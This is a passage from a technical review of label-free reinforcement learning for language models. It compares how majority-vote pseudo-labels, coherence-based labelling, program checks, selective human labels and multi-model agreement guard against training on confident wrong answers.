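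| A fixed reference | Answers or confidence from an earlier model | Errors the earlier model already made |
| Logical consistency | Rules that correct answers must obey | Falsehoods that obey the rules |
| Rephrased questions | Answers to a second wording | Misconceptions that survive rewording |
| Tool checks | The result of running a program | Misreadings that the program repeats |
| A few chosen labels | Correct answers to some questions | Errors on questions nobody chose to label |
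| Different models | Answers from other training histories | Misconceptions common to all the models |

### Abstaining, variety and fixed references

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, rescales the rewards within each question. If a share $f$ of the samples receives the reward, each of those samples gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This weight is 3 when the winning answer has 10% of the samples but only 0.8 when it has 60%. An answer that wins with a small share therefore gets a large boost per sample, even though it is more likely to be wrong.

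In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and generated with above-average uncertainty. With 32 samples per question, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 8.4% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 2.6% with TTRL. Its average gain over TTRL across five tests was only 1.6 points. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gained 7.7 points on average, mostly because TTRL collapsed on one of the tests.

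Abstaining would change nothing in the two-answer example, because the wrong majorities have 60% of the samples and lead by 20 points, enough to pass both thresholds. A method by Haoyu Wang and colleagues that makes more cautious updates when the vote is divided has the same limitation. It prevented the fall on MMLU-Pro and raised the small Qwen model to 45.3%, but on AIME 2025 it collapsed with the same two models as TTRL did.

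Encouraging varied answers has a similar limit. Yang, Xia and colleagues give less weight to questions whose samples contain very few different answers. This weighting, combined with a vote that accounts for the model's confidence, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three tests from 51.6% to 53.3%. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across questions. The small network stopped giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

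A fixed reference prevents the training targets from drifting with the model. Haoyu Wang and colleagues save a model's responses when all its samples first agree on a question. If the majority answer later changes, the model trains on the saved responses instead of the new pseudo-label. Removing this rule lowered a Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. The rule helps when the earlier consensus was right, but if it was wrong, the model keeps training on the wrong answer even after the majority changes.

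Pseudo-labels can also all come from a frozen copy of the original model, which breaks the loop completely. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as those from the current model, but training on them reproduced much less of the update that correct answers would have given. In the two-answer example, the frozen copy would give the same wrong labels on 30% of the questions.

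A calibrated reference could still correct the scale of confidence in the example. Lowering every value from 1 to 0.7 after training would reduce ECE from 0.30 to zero but leave AUROC at 0.50.

### Labels that fit together

Internal coherence maximization, a method from 2025, looks for a whole set of labels that support one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and have a pretrained model label each one true or false. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

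$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ for claim $x_i$ given the other labeled claims. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Like peer prediction, the method rewards labels that help predict other labels, but here one model makes all the predictions.

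The search usually starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. After each change, it tries to repair any contradictions and compares the new score with the old one. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor early choice. The model that calculates the score stays fixed during the search, so it can't raise the score by changing its own predictions, as the model in TTRL can.

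If labels were chosen only for predictability, they could all collapse to the same value, since a model that has just read a long list of claims labelled "true" will predict another "true". The logical rules are meant to prevent this. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be true if their final answers differ. As stated, this rule prevents labelling every solution true but not labelling every solution false, so the rest of the method still has to find a sensible set of labels.

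Models trained on the resulting labels matched models trained on correct labels, both for mathematics and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on human annotators' labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used labels produced this way to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during training. It was right on 75.0% of a standard set of comparisons, compared with 72.2% for one trained on high-quality human labels.

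The results on TruthfulQA are encouraging because they show that the method doesn't have to label a popular falsehood as true. A pretrained model may have learned both the misconception and the correction, and a coherent set of labels can bring out the correction. But the method finds the pattern that is most natural to the model, which isn't necessarily the one people want. In one test, a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun. Nothing led the model to this rule, and the method did no better than guessing. By the same reasoning, if what a model has learned about a subject is coherent but false, the labels will probably be coherent and false too. The experiments measured the accuracy of the labels, so they don't show that the method produces calibrated confidence.

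### Tool checks and chosen labels

Running a program can overturn a wrong majority because the program's output doesn't depend on how often the model gave an answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a second model translate each solution into Python. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes. Five votes worked best for their main model.

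Suppose 40% of the samples for a question from the example are right, and the check confirms half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. If each confirmed answer counts as five votes and each unconfirmed one as a single vote, the right answer gets a total weight of 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the wrong one gets 0.54 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.84. The right answer now wins the vote. A check that confirmed right and wrong answers at the same rate would not change the original winner.

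The method beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a small mathematics model's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Most other gains were about one to four points. On logic puzzles that a program could check, the method raised accuracy from 52% to 79%, while TTRL lowered it to 49%.

The program can confirm a wrong answer because the second model works from the original solution. If that solution misreads the question, the code may calculate the same wrong quantity. Liao and colleagues also found that a weak checking model could make the pseudo-labels less stable than those from an ordinary vote. Programs also can't check answers to many questions in history, law or medicine.

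People can correct errors that no program can find, but it matters which questions they mark. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Li Wang, Xiaodong Lu and colleagues (2026) showed that ignoring wrong pseudo-labels stabilised training, which confirms that these labels were the main cause of the collapse. But identifying all of them requires the correct answers. The researchers' method, CARE, instead trains one small classifier to predict which pseudo-labels are reliable and another to predict how much a correct label would change the update. People mark the doubtful questions whose labels are predicted to matter most, and training ignores the other doubtful ones.

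A label is especially useful when the right answer appears among the samples but loses the vote. If the question has only two possible answers, the label then reverses the reward for every sample. If none of the samples is right, the label only prevents the model from learning the wrong answer, because there is no correct sample to reward.

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
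|---|---|
| None | 25.4% |
| TTRL | 36.5% |
| 20% of labels chosen at random, pseudo-labels for the rest | 35.5% |
| 20% most valuable labels, pseudo-labels for the rest | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% of labels | 43.6% |
| All labels | 44.6% |

Labelling a random 20% of questions didn't help because the model still trained on wrong majorities among the other 80%. Even choosing labels with full knowledge of their value reached only 39.5%, so much of CARE's advantage must come from discarding doubtful pseudo-labels. The gap to full labelling was larger for a 4-billion-parameter model, which reached 37.1% compared with 41.1% with full labelling.

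CARE still uses human labels. Its classifiers judge reliability partly from how the samples divide and from the model's internal state. If a misconception looks like a well-known fact on both measures, the classifier may accept it, and no person will check the answer. Having people check a few randomly chosen confident answers would cover this gap.

### Rephrased questions and several models

A question's wording may lead a model to a wrong answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) therefore adds rephrased versions of the training questions. On three Qwen models, majority accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority training. But the benefit hasn't been consistent. In 30 comparisons by Haoyu Wang and colleagues, the method scored below TTRL in 23 and above it in two.

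Another method, Self-Harmony, scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its vote shares under the two wordings of a question, which is low if either share is low. An answer with 70% of the votes under one wording and 10% under the other scores 0.175. An answer with 30% and 40% scores 0.343 and wins, although its ordinary average is lower. *Timbre* (2026) extends this to questions about images and adjusts the weight of each wording during training. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but a model that has learned a falsehood will usually repeat it under any wording.

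Different models provide a stronger test because they may not share the belief. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu trained one model on solutions whose answers matched the consensus of other models. This raised a small model's accuracy on the main mathematics test by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for training on correct answers. It also clearly beat training on the model's own majority, but accuracy on the two other tests fell by about one point. A 7-billion-parameter model improved on all three tests, by 8.5 points on MATH-500, 5.7 on school mathematics and 2.7 on GPQA. Liu doesn't report how much the results vary between runs, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact gains.

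In this set-up, only one model learns and the others stay fixed. Training several models together is riskier for confidence estimates, because the models may lose the differences that made their agreement informative. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of the questions and have independent errors. They all agree on 37% of the questions, and 93% of those answers are right. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time. If all three train on the majority answers until they reproduce them, each becomes right on 78% of the questions. But they then agree on every question, so their agreement no longer separates the answers that were 93% reliable from those that were 70% reliable.

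Researchers have begun to train different models together with reinforcement learning, as in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), and peer-predictive self-training also updates several models at once. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that models and the evaluators trained alongside them may adapt to one another while their performance by independent measures stalls or declines. Higher accuracy after joint training is therefore not enough to show that agreement is still a useful measure of confidence. Researchers would also need to measure how often the models make the same mistake before and after training, which requires answers marked right or wrong. They could record the models' votes before training to preserve the original disagreements. They could also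 keep one model out of the joint training and compare it with the others on new questions, though this would not reveal errors that model already shares with the group.
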